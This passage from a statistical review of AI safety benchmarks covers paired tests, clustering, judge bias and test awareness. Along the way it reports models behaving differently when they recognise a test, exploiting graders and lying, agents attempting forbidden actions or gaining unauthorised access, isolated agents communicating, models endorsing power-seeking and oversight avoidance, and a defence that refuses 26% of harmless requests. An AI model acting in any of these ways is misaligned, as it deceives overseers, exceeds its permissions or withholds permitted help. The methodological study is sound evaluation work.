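Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten guardrails the same 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. The score is again accuracy. Young compared the guardrails in pairs with McNemar's test and used the Bonferroni correction to allow for all 45 possible pairs. This correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a difference needed a p-value below 0.0011 to count as significant.

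Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy at 85.3% (95% interval 83.4–87.1%), followed by WildGuard-7B at 82.8% (80.8–84.8%). The intervals overlap, and an unpaired test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.06. But Young reports p-values below 0.001 for Qwen3Guard against every other guardrail, including WildGuard.

Pairing can explain this. Qwen3Guard was right on about 37 more prompts than WildGuard, with 212 errors against 249. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001 only if the two models disagreed on at most about 125 prompts, which means they shared at least 168 errors. These shared errors widen both models' separate intervals but don't affect McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong.

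The result is still specific to this mixture of prompts. Despite a p-value below 0.001 on all 1,445 prompts, the order changed on the 145 that Young had written for the study, which often presented a harmful request as research or company business. On these, Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 33.8% and WildGuard's was 41.5%. LlamaGuard-3-1B, sixth overall, did best with 51.0%, about three standard errors above Qwen3Guard even without pairing. Part of that lead comes from blocking more prompts of all kinds, which raises accuracy here because 135 of the 145 prompts were harmful. In the full test, LlamaGuard-3-1B wrongly blocked 36% of the harmless prompts.

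### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Many readers assume that two AI models do not differ significantly if their separate 95% intervals overlap. This rule is much stricter than it looks. Suppose each score has a standard error of $s$. The intervals separate only if the scores differ by more than $2\times1.96\,s$. The standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two AI models' item scores, so the rule requires a difference of at least

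$$\frac{3.92}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96.

| Correlation between item scores | Standard errors required | Equivalent two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 6.2 | less than one in a billion |

The rule is too strict for a 5% test even when the two AI models' results are uncorrelated, because it adds the standard errors instead of their squares. It also ignores any correlation, so the more the models tend to do badly on the same items, the more the rule overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them.

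The separate intervals for the unsafe rates of A and B are 2.1–5.9% and 3.7–8.3%. If the proportions stayed the same, the paired interval would exclude zero at about 480 items, but the separate intervals would overlap until about 1,800.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recommend declaring no winner when intervals overlap. They consider the rule simple and transparent, and expect it to reduce "leaderboard churn" and the over-interpretation of tiny gaps. The rule also takes little computation, because their intervals come from a formula rather than resampling. An evaluator can keep running trials until the intervals are narrow enough.

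Requiring that two AI models' intervals not overlap offers some protection when a leaderboard allows dozens of comparisons. An explicit correction like Young's works better, because the strictness of the overlap rule depends on the correlation between the models, not on the number of comparisons. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equally safe, since any small test produces wide intervals.

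The rule that two intervals must not overlap wastes less data in the setting Hariri and colleagues had in mind. They ask AI models the same mathematics questions up to 80 times each, and their uncertainty covers only the randomness of the answers to those questions. With the questions fixed, the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's, so there is no correlation to account for. For their rankings, they use a better rule, which divides the difference between two models' scores by the standard error of that difference. In one simulation on 30 questions, they needed 285 trials per question for a gap of 1.3 points to reach 1.96 standard errors. The non-overlap rule would need about twice as many.

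### Which conclusions hold for a defence against long conversations

The guardrail studies measure detection, while Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, measured how AI models themselves reply when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The researchers trained models to state whether they would comply or refuse before replying. One version was trained using a rule that checked this decision, and the other using a separate AI model that judged the reply. They tested both versions and six existing defences on 3,738 scripted conversations, divided into five sets of 500 to 1,400. The score is the share of conversations whose final reply GPT-5 mini judged safe.

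Ma and colleagues gave each score its own interval and checked whether the intervals overlapped. They write that the safety conclusions "are resolved unevenly". The table shows their three main examples, all for defences built on the AI model Qwen3-8B.

| Comparison | Safe replies, % | Ma and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-trained version and MUSE-D, average of five sets | 93.4 ± 0.9 and 85.7 ± 1.2 | Clearly better |
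| Judge-trained version and MUSE-D, average of five sets | 87.6 ± 1.1 and 85.7 ± 1.2 | Comparable |
| Rule-trained version and MTSA, human-written attacks | 75.2 ± 3.6 and 70.9 ± 3.8 | Not separated |

The second reading is too cautious, because the interval for the difference, 1.9 ± 1.6 points, excludes zero even without pairing. In the third comparison, the unpaired difference is 4.3 ± 5.2 points, so the interval includes zero. But both AI models faced the same 537 attacks, and the paired interval would exclude zero if the correlation between their results were about one third or more. A paired test on the existing results would settle whether it does.

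None of these intervals includes uncertainty about the judge. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other judges. On the human-written attacks, the rule-trained version led MTSA by 4.3 points under GPT-5 mini and 7.5 under StrongREJECT, but trailed it by 3.0 under Qwen3Guard. It led MUSE-D on that set under all six judges.

The rule-trained version also refused 26% of the harmless requests in a standard test of over-caution, compared with 7% for the original Qwen3-8B. That gap is far outside the intervals too. The claim that the trained AI model is "safer" is well supported on these attacks, but its greater over-caution is a drawback that the safety score does not measure.

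### A good detector and a safe agent

In a second experiment, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested whether the best of the four guardrails, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, made an agent safer. They took 40 ordinary computer tasks that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete and turned them into 45 tasks with a hidden hazard. For example, the user asks the agent to save a presentation under a name that already exists on the desktop, and a careless agent overwrites the old file. They ran the agent alone, and then with the guardrail checking each action.

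| Outcome of 45 tasks | Agent alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan call this a small improvement. It is almost no statistical evidence that the guardrail improves safety, because only two tasks changed between unsafe and not unsafe. Both changes favoured the guardrail, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

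Part of the reason is that the 324 actions were easier on average. Only 58 came from tasks with hidden hazards, and on those Gemini was right 29 times and GPT 5.1 33 times. Gemini clearly led over all items, but it had no lead on the kind of action that mattered in the second experiment. The four-item difference is also too small to establish that GPT 5.1 is better on those actions.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) applies the same paired methods directly to behaviour. It compares seven AI models with and without tools on three safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them. In all 21 McNemar tests, the model refused less often with tools and the p-value was below 0.05. Two of these results would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction, but all 21 would be under Holm's method,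 which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on. Holm's method has the same guarantee against false positives and never rejects fewer hypotheses, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) uses McNemar's test to rank AI models by how often they produce malicious output on the same 1,377 prompts, and places Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. A second analysis uses only the 637 prompts that every model completed without a content filter intervening. The first analysis compares the products as people use them, filters included. The second comes closer to comparing the models alone, but it excludes every prompt that any product's filter blocked, and these may well be the most dangerous ones.

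Behaviour also varies from run to run. *SafeStart* (2026), which examines a shortcut for running some AI models more cheaply, includes reruns of the unchanged models on the same 472 harmful requests. The settings should have produced identical answers each time, but small differences in how the hardware does its calculations changed some of them. Across 84 comparisons, the share of harmful responses shifted by as much as 2.75 points, or 13 requests. A typical shift is smaller, but the largest exceeds the 2-point gap between A and B.

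### Close rivals on a large benchmark

More items help, but models with similar scores can remain hard to separate even on a benchmark far larger than these. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine AI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions that measures knowledge, not safety. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

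| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 |

Each of these three gaps is more than two standard errors from zero by the ordinary unpaired formula, so each would have passed a 5% test on its own. The correction is appropriate for someone who wants to trust the whole ranking, but a buyer who had decided in advance to compare only Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o would not need it.

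Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because only the average scores were public. He points out that a paired test would probably be more powerful, and says that at most three gaps are unresolved. That limit holds if the questions are independent. If they come in related groups, the true uncertainty is larger, and more than three gaps could be unresolved.

### How much dependence the clear results can tolerate

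The same reservation applies to most of the safety results. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan sometimes took several actions from the same run of an agent. MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine other languages, and a bootstrap that resamples individual instances treats versions of the same prompt as unrelated. Ma and colleagues' averages are an exception because their bootstrap keeps conversations about the same harmful behaviour together.

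Large gaps can remain statistically significant even when observations are strongly dependent. Gemini's lead of 16.6 ± 5.9 points over GPT 5.1 would include zero only if the interval were 2.8 times as wide, which would mean the 324 actions carried no more information than about 41 independent ones. Other results would lose significance if their standard errors were slightly larger. BabelGuard's interval on Nemotron queries starts at 0.01, and the weakest of the 21 tests of tool use, with a p-value of 0.038, would miss the 5% threshold if its standard error were 6% larger.

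## Whether benchmark items are independent and exchangeable

Where a benchmark's items came from affects whether the dependence between them is strong enough to overturn a published result. For example, a benchmark with ten wordings of each request holds less information than one of the same size in which every item is a different request.

### Why exchangeability is enough for the estimate

LOO uses each left-out observation in place of a new one. If the items are exchangeable, a left-out item is related to the other 399 in the same way as a new item would be, so the substitution is justified even if the items are dependent. When the AI models are frozen, the average of 400 differences has the same expected value as a single difference, however strongly the items depend on each other, so A's lead of 2.0 points over B is an unbiased estimate of its expected lead on another item from the same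 process.

The standard error needs more than this. Suppose each item difference has variance $s^2$ and any two differences have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{s^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]=\frac{(1-r)s^2}{n}+r s^2 .$$

The usual formula for the squared standard error divides the sample variance by $n$. The sample variance measures only how much the items differ from each other, so anything that shifts them all together cancels out. For exchangeable item scores with variance $s^2$ and pairwise correlation $r$, its expected value is $(1-r)s^2$. The formula therefore estimates $(1-r)s^2/n$ and omits $r s^2$, which does not shrink as the benchmark grows.

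In the 400-item example, $s^2$ is about 0.0497. A correlation of only 0.02 raises the true standard error from 1.1 points to 3.3 and reduces A's lead from 1.8 standard errors to 0.6. With that correlation, even a million items could not bring the standard error below 3.2 points.

An evaluator could not detect the problem from the 400 results. Suppose many authors each write a benchmark to the same specification, and A's true lead over B varies from one author's items to another's with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Two items by the same author then have a correlation of 0.02. An evaluator with one benchmark sees only one author's items, all shifted by the same unknown amount. Vehtari notes that exchangeability lets an analyst treat the items as conditionally independent, meaning independent once such shared quantities are fixed. The usual standard error is then correct for more items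 by the same author but too small for items by other authors. The evaluator can find out how much too small only by testing A and B on several authors' benchmarks.

Items can share influences other than authorship. For example, an AI judge that misreads B's style of refusal would shift every item difference in the same direction. Pairing gives some protection, because an influence that makes items harder for both models by the same amount cancels out.

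### Clusters that the evaluator can see

Evaluators can do more when they know which items belong together. Miller starts by assuming that the questions are independent draws from an unseen, infinitely large population of questions. For questions that come in groups, he assumes instead that the groups are independent draws, and lets questions within a group depend on each other in any way. If $d_{ic}$ is the difference on item $i$ of cluster $c$, the paired, clustered standard error of the mean is

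$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The evaluator adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, the squared totals are large and the standard error rises. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel and the standard error is close to the usual one.

Miller used Anthropic's AI models to measure the effect on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same school mathematics problems in ten languages.

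| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. These benchmarks measure ability, and the standard errors are for one AI model's score. The standard error of a difference between two AI models could well be inflated less, since pairing their scores by question removes some of the variation that questions in a cluster share.

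If every cluster has $m$ items and the correlation within clusters is $r$, clustering multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)r$. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. Suppose the item differences between A and B have a similar correlation, 0.3, and the 400 items are rewordings of a smaller number of requests.

| Composition of the 400 items | Variance multiplied by | Standard error, in points | A's lead, in standard errors |
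|---|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, 1 wording each | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 requests, 4 wordings each | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 40 requests, 10 wordings each | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 requests, 40 wordings each | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

With 40 requests, the 400 items give about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points. Even an unlimited number of wordings for each request would reduce the standard error only from 2.1 points to 1.9.

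Suppose the 14 discordant items favouring A came from three requests, with 5, 5 and 4 wordings, and the 6 favouring B came from two requests, with 3 wordings each. The clustered formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Three requests favour A and two favour B, which is almost no evidence that A is safer. McNemar's test on individual items ignores the grouping and would still give a p-value of 0.058.

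The clustered formula corrects only for the clusters that the evaluator labels. If one author wrote all 40 requests, the formula does not account for that author's influence on them. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations showed that the formula is also unreliable on small benchmarks.

### Leaving out a whole group

Leave-one-group-out cross-validation applies the same idea to LOO. The analyst removes one group of items, fits the statistical model to the rest, predicts the removed items, and repeats this for every group.

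For frozen AI models, the estimate stays the same because nobody refits them. The standard error changes because the observations are now the 40 group totals instead of the 400 item differences. When all groups are the same size, the result is almost exactly Miller's clustered standard error.

For a probe or other filter, the estimate changes too, because the filter is no longer trained on nine wordings of a request before being tested on the tenth. Vehtari says the right level to leave out depends on which generalisation is of interest, and that an analyst can use several. His example is brain signals, where predicting a new person's signals is scientifically more interesting than predicting more signals from the same people. Even then, the result covers only the kind of people in the study, such as young university students. A developer could leave out one wording, one request or one category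 of hazard at a time, which would probably give progressively worse scores. The drop from one level to the next would show how much the filter relies on having been trained on similar items.

Removing a whole group greatly changes the statistical model's estimates for that group, so the usual shortcut of reweighting a single fit generally fails. The developer then has to refit the model without each group in turn, which takes only 40 fits for 40 requests.

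### Two hundred requests in sixty languages

Safety benchmarks can have clusters far larger than ten wordings. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful words with blanks, translated and rephrased the resulting templates, and filled the blanks in many ways. Some of the prompts are harmless versions for measuring over-caution.

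Prompts derived from the same request share its content, so Neuwinger and colleagues' bootstrap resamples the original requests rather than individual prompts, keeping all the prompts derived from each request together. The AI model Olmo-3.1-32B responded unsafely to 13.7% of the roughly 170,000 translated prompts, with a 95% interval of 12.2–15.2%. Treating these prompts as independent would have given an interval about one ninth as wide, from 13.5% to 13.9%.

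A weak correlation of about 0.1 between variants of the same request is enough to explain this large effect, because each request has nearly 900 translated variants. The prompts give about as much information about Olmo's overall rate as 2,000 independent prompts would. That is still ten times the number of requests, so the variants do add information.

The choice of unit also changes comparisons between AI models. Apertus-70B responded unsafely to 13.0% of the translated prompts, 0.7 percentage points less than Olmo. If the prompts were independent, that gap would be about six standard errors from zero. Based on the intervals that use requests as the unit, it is only about half a standard error from zero.

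Resampling requests can still produce an interval of zero width. Olmo gave no unsafe responses to the 200 original English requests, so its reported interval runs from 0% to 0%, although the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Neuwinger and colleagues also measured how similar the outcomes were for prompts from the same template, using 500 requests from another source. They filled each template in up to five ways. For Apertus-70B, every fill produced an unsafe response in 5.8% of templates, compared with an expected 0.14% if the fills failed independently. Yet the fills were far from interchangeable, since 14.4% of templates produced an unsafe response with the first fill alone and 25.8% produced at least one across all fills. Keeping only one variant of each request would make the items closer to independent but would miss many failures.

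Items sometimes belong to two kinds of cluster at once, such as a language and a request. In a separate test, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic names in the prompts with local groups, institutions and events. This raised Apertus-8B's unsafe rate by 2.25 points on average (95% interval 1.28–3.24). The interval comes from resampling 58 languages, so it describes how the result might vary with other languages but the same requests.

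It provides little evidence about other requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues resampled requests, the separate intervals were 8.4–16.5% for the localised prompts and 8.4–11.9% for the translated ones, which imply standard errors of about 2.1 and 0.9 points. Even if the two rates were perfectly correlated across draws, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points and would be less than two standard errors from zero. The finding is therefore well supported for new languages but doubtful for new requests. A claim about both would require resampling both.

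### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Evaluations of AI agents often use few scenarios and run each one many times. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained versions of several AI models on different written principles. The "virtuous" versions learned to value autonomy and excellence, and the "subordinate" ones learned to defer to human authority. In one evaluation, an employer orders the agent to do something harmful, such as shipping contaminated food. The evaluation has ten situations with one prompt each, and each AI model answered every prompt 240 or 270 times, for a total of 2,460 responses.

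If these were 2,460 independent items, a gap of 2.8 points between two AI models would always be statistically significant. But for a claim about situations of this kind in general, there are only ten items. If one model were safer in eight of the ten and less safe in two, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.11. More repetitions would make it clearer which model is safer in each situation, but they would not increase the number of situations.

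Another, broader evaluation of theirs asks AI models whether they would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories, including statements about acquiring power and avoiding human oversight. In the versions based on Qwen3.5, the virtuous AI model gave the riskier answer to 49.7% of the statements and the subordinate one to 29.1%. The reported p-value of about $10^{-16}$ treats the statements as independent, but many of them express similar wishes. Using the 13 category results as the observations instead gives a difference of 20.6 points with a standard error of 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.0002, which is much weaker evidence than reported but still strong.

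Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, acknowledge the problem of repeated runs in their own analysis. They tested whether six AI models, working as agents, would attempt forbidden actions such as retrieving confidential patient records. They used 42 scenarios, each in two wordings, and ran every configuration three times. They also compared three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Of the 18 comparisons between two system prompts for the same model, 16 were significant after a Bonferroni correction.

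Cartagena and Teixeira write that runs of the same configuration are positively correlated and that this makes their standard errors too small. As a check, they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time keeping one randomly chosen run per configuration. Of the 16 findings, 13 remained significant, and the other three were the smallest effects. This removes the dependence between runs, but the roughly 84 remaining results in each group still include two wordings of every scenario.

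Their test also has a flaw that works in the opposite direction, because it treats the two groups as separate samples although every scenario appears in both. Averaging all runs and wordings of each scenario, then analysing the 42 paired differences, would deal with both problems without discarding any data.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated, although evaluators usually assume that separate runs cannot influence each other.

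### How much six domains change a comparison

We can also use Cartagena and Teixeira's results to roughly measure clustering in a comparison between AI models. The scenarios come from six domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden actions in 80% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 31% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 21%. The table compares the standard error calculated by treating the runs (about 756 per AI model) as independent with the standard error calculated from the six domain-level differences.

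| Comparison | Gap, in points | Standard error from runs | Standard error from domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

Claude's lead remains convincing, with a p-value of about 0.002 even though there are only six domains. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of that lead to Claude's tendency to use no tools at all, rather than to better judgment about which actions are allowed. GPT-5.2's lead over DeepSeek looks much weaker. It is 4.5 standard errors from zero when calculated from runs but 2.0 when calculated from domains, which with six observations corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. More than half of the lead comes from infrastructure, where GPT-5.2 was 33 points ahead. In pharmaceuticals, education and law, the two models were within 2 points of each other.

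The choice of standard error depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how these AI models behave in other regulated fields needs the larger one, though Cartagena and Teixeira did not choose the six domains at random. For a claim about these six domains only, differences between them are not sampling error, and the evaluator can treat them as fixed categories. Runs would still be clustered by scenario within each domain.

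### How items get into a benchmark

Both standard errors assume that the items or clusters were drawn at random from some population. Researchers often use whatever items are available instead. For example, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, an existing list of harmful requests. This matters less for the paper's main purpose, which was to compare different presentations of the same requests. But if the order of the list is not random, the first 100 may differ from the rest in ways that favour one AI model. Drawing 100 at random would have taken no more effort and would have justified a standard error for the whole list.

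The mix of topics in a benchmark can determine which AI model looks safer. Neuwinger and colleagues report unsafe rates by category for the translated HarmBench prompts, and these rates show that two versions of Apertus have opposite weaknesses.

| Category | Requests | Apertus-8B unsafe, % | Apertus-70B unsafe, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 25.1 | 11.6 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 8.8 | 24.9 |
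| All six categories | 200 | 10.1 | 13.0 |

Apertus-8B is safer overall on this mix of requests. If the benchmark had contained 42 more requests about misinformation, with the same unsafe rates, the two models would have tied. No standard error accounts for the choice of mix, because resampling reproduces the existing mix on average.

An AI model may react differently to prompts in its own style, which can be a problem if it fills in the templates for a benchmark it is tested on. Gemma-4-31B-IT generated the variants for Neuwinger and colleagues' benchmark and is also one of the AI models they compared on it. There is no evidence that this helped or harmed its score, but using a generator that was not being compared would have avoided the concern.

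The most serious bias arises when authors keep items because a particular AI model failed on them. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate requests. Models A and B are each vulnerable to 100 of them and respond unsafely to those half the time, so both have an unsafe rate of 5%. Both models are vulnerable to 40 of the same requests. The authors send every request to B once and keep the roughly 50 that produce an unsafe response. A is also vulnerable to about 20 of these.

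When an evaluator later runs both AI models on the 50 items, B gives about 25 unsafe responses (50%) and A about 10 (20%), although the two are equally safe on the full set of candidates. The discordant items would split about 20 to 5 in A's favour, and the exact test would give a p-value of 0.002. The test works correctly here, since A is safer on requests that B has already failed. Independent sampling doesn't prevent the problem, because the items can be independent draws from a population that the authors have filtered against B. Adding more items from that population would make the wrong conclusion, that A is safer overall, look more certain.

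Authors can reduce the bias by searching for difficult items with AI models that are outside the comparison and preferably unrelated to the models in it. They can also search equally hard against every AI model they compare, and record which model failed each item during the search. An evaluator could then check whether A's lead comes mainly from items selected because B failed them.

Leaving out items after seeing the results can cause a similar bias. Del Pinal and colleagues excluded the copyright category of HarmBench from one analysis, explaining that their AI models had no safety training on it and "uniformly performed quite badly". They could have given the first reason before testing, but the second depends on the results. Since all their versions did badly, the exclusion probably improves their absolute scores more than it affects the comparison among them.

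Missing responses can unintentionally have the same effect. Neuwinger and colleagues exclude repetitive, empty or unfinished responses before judging the rest. In their second set of prompts, this left 99.9% of the responses from Gemma but only 85.3% of those from Apertus-70B. If unusable responses are more common on certain requests or in certain languages, the two AI models are no longer compared on the same items. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to prompts that both models answered, or check how much the result would change if every missing response were unsafe.

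### A benchmark as its own population

A developer might answer that the claim is only that A is safer than B on this list of hazards, which the benchmark's designers chose because they matter, not as a sample from a larger set. Vehtari describes a comparable case in opinion polling. A poll that covers every US state includes the whole population of states, so its result doesn't have to generalise to other states.

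The defence is sound within its limits. If the items are fixed, correlation between them due to a common author or request no longer matters. The only sampling uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses, and repeated runs are the right way to measure it. The 240 or more responses to each of Del Pinal and colleagues' ten prompts are enough to estimate each AI model's behaviour on a single prompt to within about 6 percentage points at worst, and its average across the ten to within about 2. This approach suits regulators who require an AI model to refuse a specific list of requests.

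However, the developer can then make no claim about requests outside the list, including rewordings of requests on it. Vehtari notes the same limit for the US states, since data on all of them don't show what would happen in other countries or future years. A fixed list is also easier to train against. The narrow claim would be true of an AI model that had learned to refuse those exact prompts, even if it were no safer on other requests.

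Vehtari suggests leaving out one state at a time to see whether the others predict it, even when the list of states is complete. With frozen AI models, an evaluator can do something similar by recalculating the lead without each category in turn. GPT-5.2's 10-point lead over DeepSeek falls to about 5 points without infrastructure. The 10-point lead is still correct for the six domains together, but a buyer in a seventh domain would have little reason to expect the same lead.

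## Whether a benchmark result holds in real use

If an evaluator could test A and B on an unlimited number of independent items, the standard error would fall to zero and the evaluator would know A's lead on the benchmark exactly. A's lead in ordinary use could still be smaller, or negative. Let $b_A$ be A's true unsafe rate in use minus its measured rate on the benchmark, and let $b_B$ be the same quantity for B. Then

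$$\text{A's lead in use}=\text{A's lead on the benchmark}+(b_B-b_A).$$

The standard error describes only the first term on the right. If both models are five points worse in use than on the benchmark, the measured rates are wrong, but A is still 2.0 points ahead. The order reverses only if A's rate rises over 2.0 points more than B's does, so an error can change the ranking only if it affects the two models unequally.

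### A judge that errs more often on one AI model

Most large benchmarks rely on an AI judge to decide which responses are unsafe. Suppose A and B are both truly unsafe on 4% of items, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from either. But it wrongly flags 1% of A's safe responses and 3% of B's. The measured unsafe rates are then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{A: }&0.04\times0.90+0.96\times0.01=0.046,\\ \text{B: }&0.04\times0.90+0.96\times0.03=0.065.\end{aligned}$$

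Model A appears to lead by 1.9 points although the two models are equally safe. With 12,000 items and the same spread of item differences as in the 400-item example, this false lead would be more than nine standard errors from zero. A judge with the same error rates for both models would shrink a true gap but not reverse it, provided it flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones. Unequal error rates can reverse the order, which may be why the ranking of two defences against long conversations, described earlier, depended on which AI model judged the replies.

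A set of responses labelled by people makes a correction possible. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a long-standing method, which estimates the judge's error rates from the labelled responses and solves for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{s-f},$$

where $s$ is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags and $f$ is the share of safe ones that it flags by mistake. The evaluator has to estimate $f$ separately for each AI model. Using the average of 2% for both in the example gives 2.9% for A and 5.1% for B, which makes the false lead slightly larger.

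Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating $s$ and $f$. It is the method behind evalstats, the software that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces. In its simplest form, the evaluator averages the judge's item differences $j_i$ over all $N$ items, then adds the average gap between the human differences $h_i$ and the judge's on a random subset $L$ of $n$ items:

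$$\hat\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}j_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in L}(h_i-j_i).$$

In the example, the first term approaches 1.9 points and the second −1.9. The interval is wider than the uncorrected one because it includes the uncertainty in the second term. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the human differences, the corrected comparison is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

human-labelled items. With 400 items, 100 of them labelled, and $\rho^2=0.4$, that is 143 items. A's original lead of 2.0 points would then be only 1.1 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.8.

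The paper uses 860 student essays on four topics to show the danger of skipping this step. Six AI judges scored the essays, and their average agreed with human raters at a level conventionally called substantial. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). After the judges' scores were corrected with 30 labelled essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31. The study compared topics rather than AI models, but the bias works the same way. In simulations with yes-or-no scores, an uncorrected judge with even higher agreement produced false positives about 37% of the time.

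The recommended 30 labels are too few when the judge's errors are rare. In the example, the judge wrongly flags about 3% of B's responses, and 30 random labels would include none of these errors about 40% of the time. Evalstats would then treat the judge as perfect. The paper suggests adding imaginary disagreements to the labelled set in such cases, which makes the interval better reflect the uncertainty but doesn't show which model the judge favours.

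### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In half of the experiment, the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark.

| AI model | Took the shortcut, without the line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
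|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is ahead with or without the line, but adding the line doubles its lead from 23 points to 46. A third model that took the shortcut 20% of the time either way would rank below Fable 5.2 with the line and above it without the line. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice has the impression that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

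Artificial prompts can also make AI models look less safe. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with public weights. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when the prompt presented a request as hypothetical. Of 140 effects of framing on requests from HarmBench, 21 were statistically significant, and compliance rose by up to 30 points. A cue that lowers refusals would make a benchmark understate safety in use, although Nayan and colleagues regard benchmark results as an optimistic bound on it. Since most of the effects were not significant and some were large, framing could well reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

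An agent may also be less careful when it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. No comparison was run without the false statement, so the incidents don't show how much it contributed.

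Models also differ in how often they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. These figures come from an AI judge's reading of the models' internal activity. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an evaluator can't correct for test awareness when comparing two of these models.

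### Tests that reach the training data

Suppose B's developer trains it on half of the benchmark items, and B learns to refuse only those exact requests. Its measured unsafe rate falls from 6% to 3%, below A's 4%, although it is no safer on new requests. If A had also been trained on those items with the same effect, both measured rates would be too low, but A would still correctly rank as safer.

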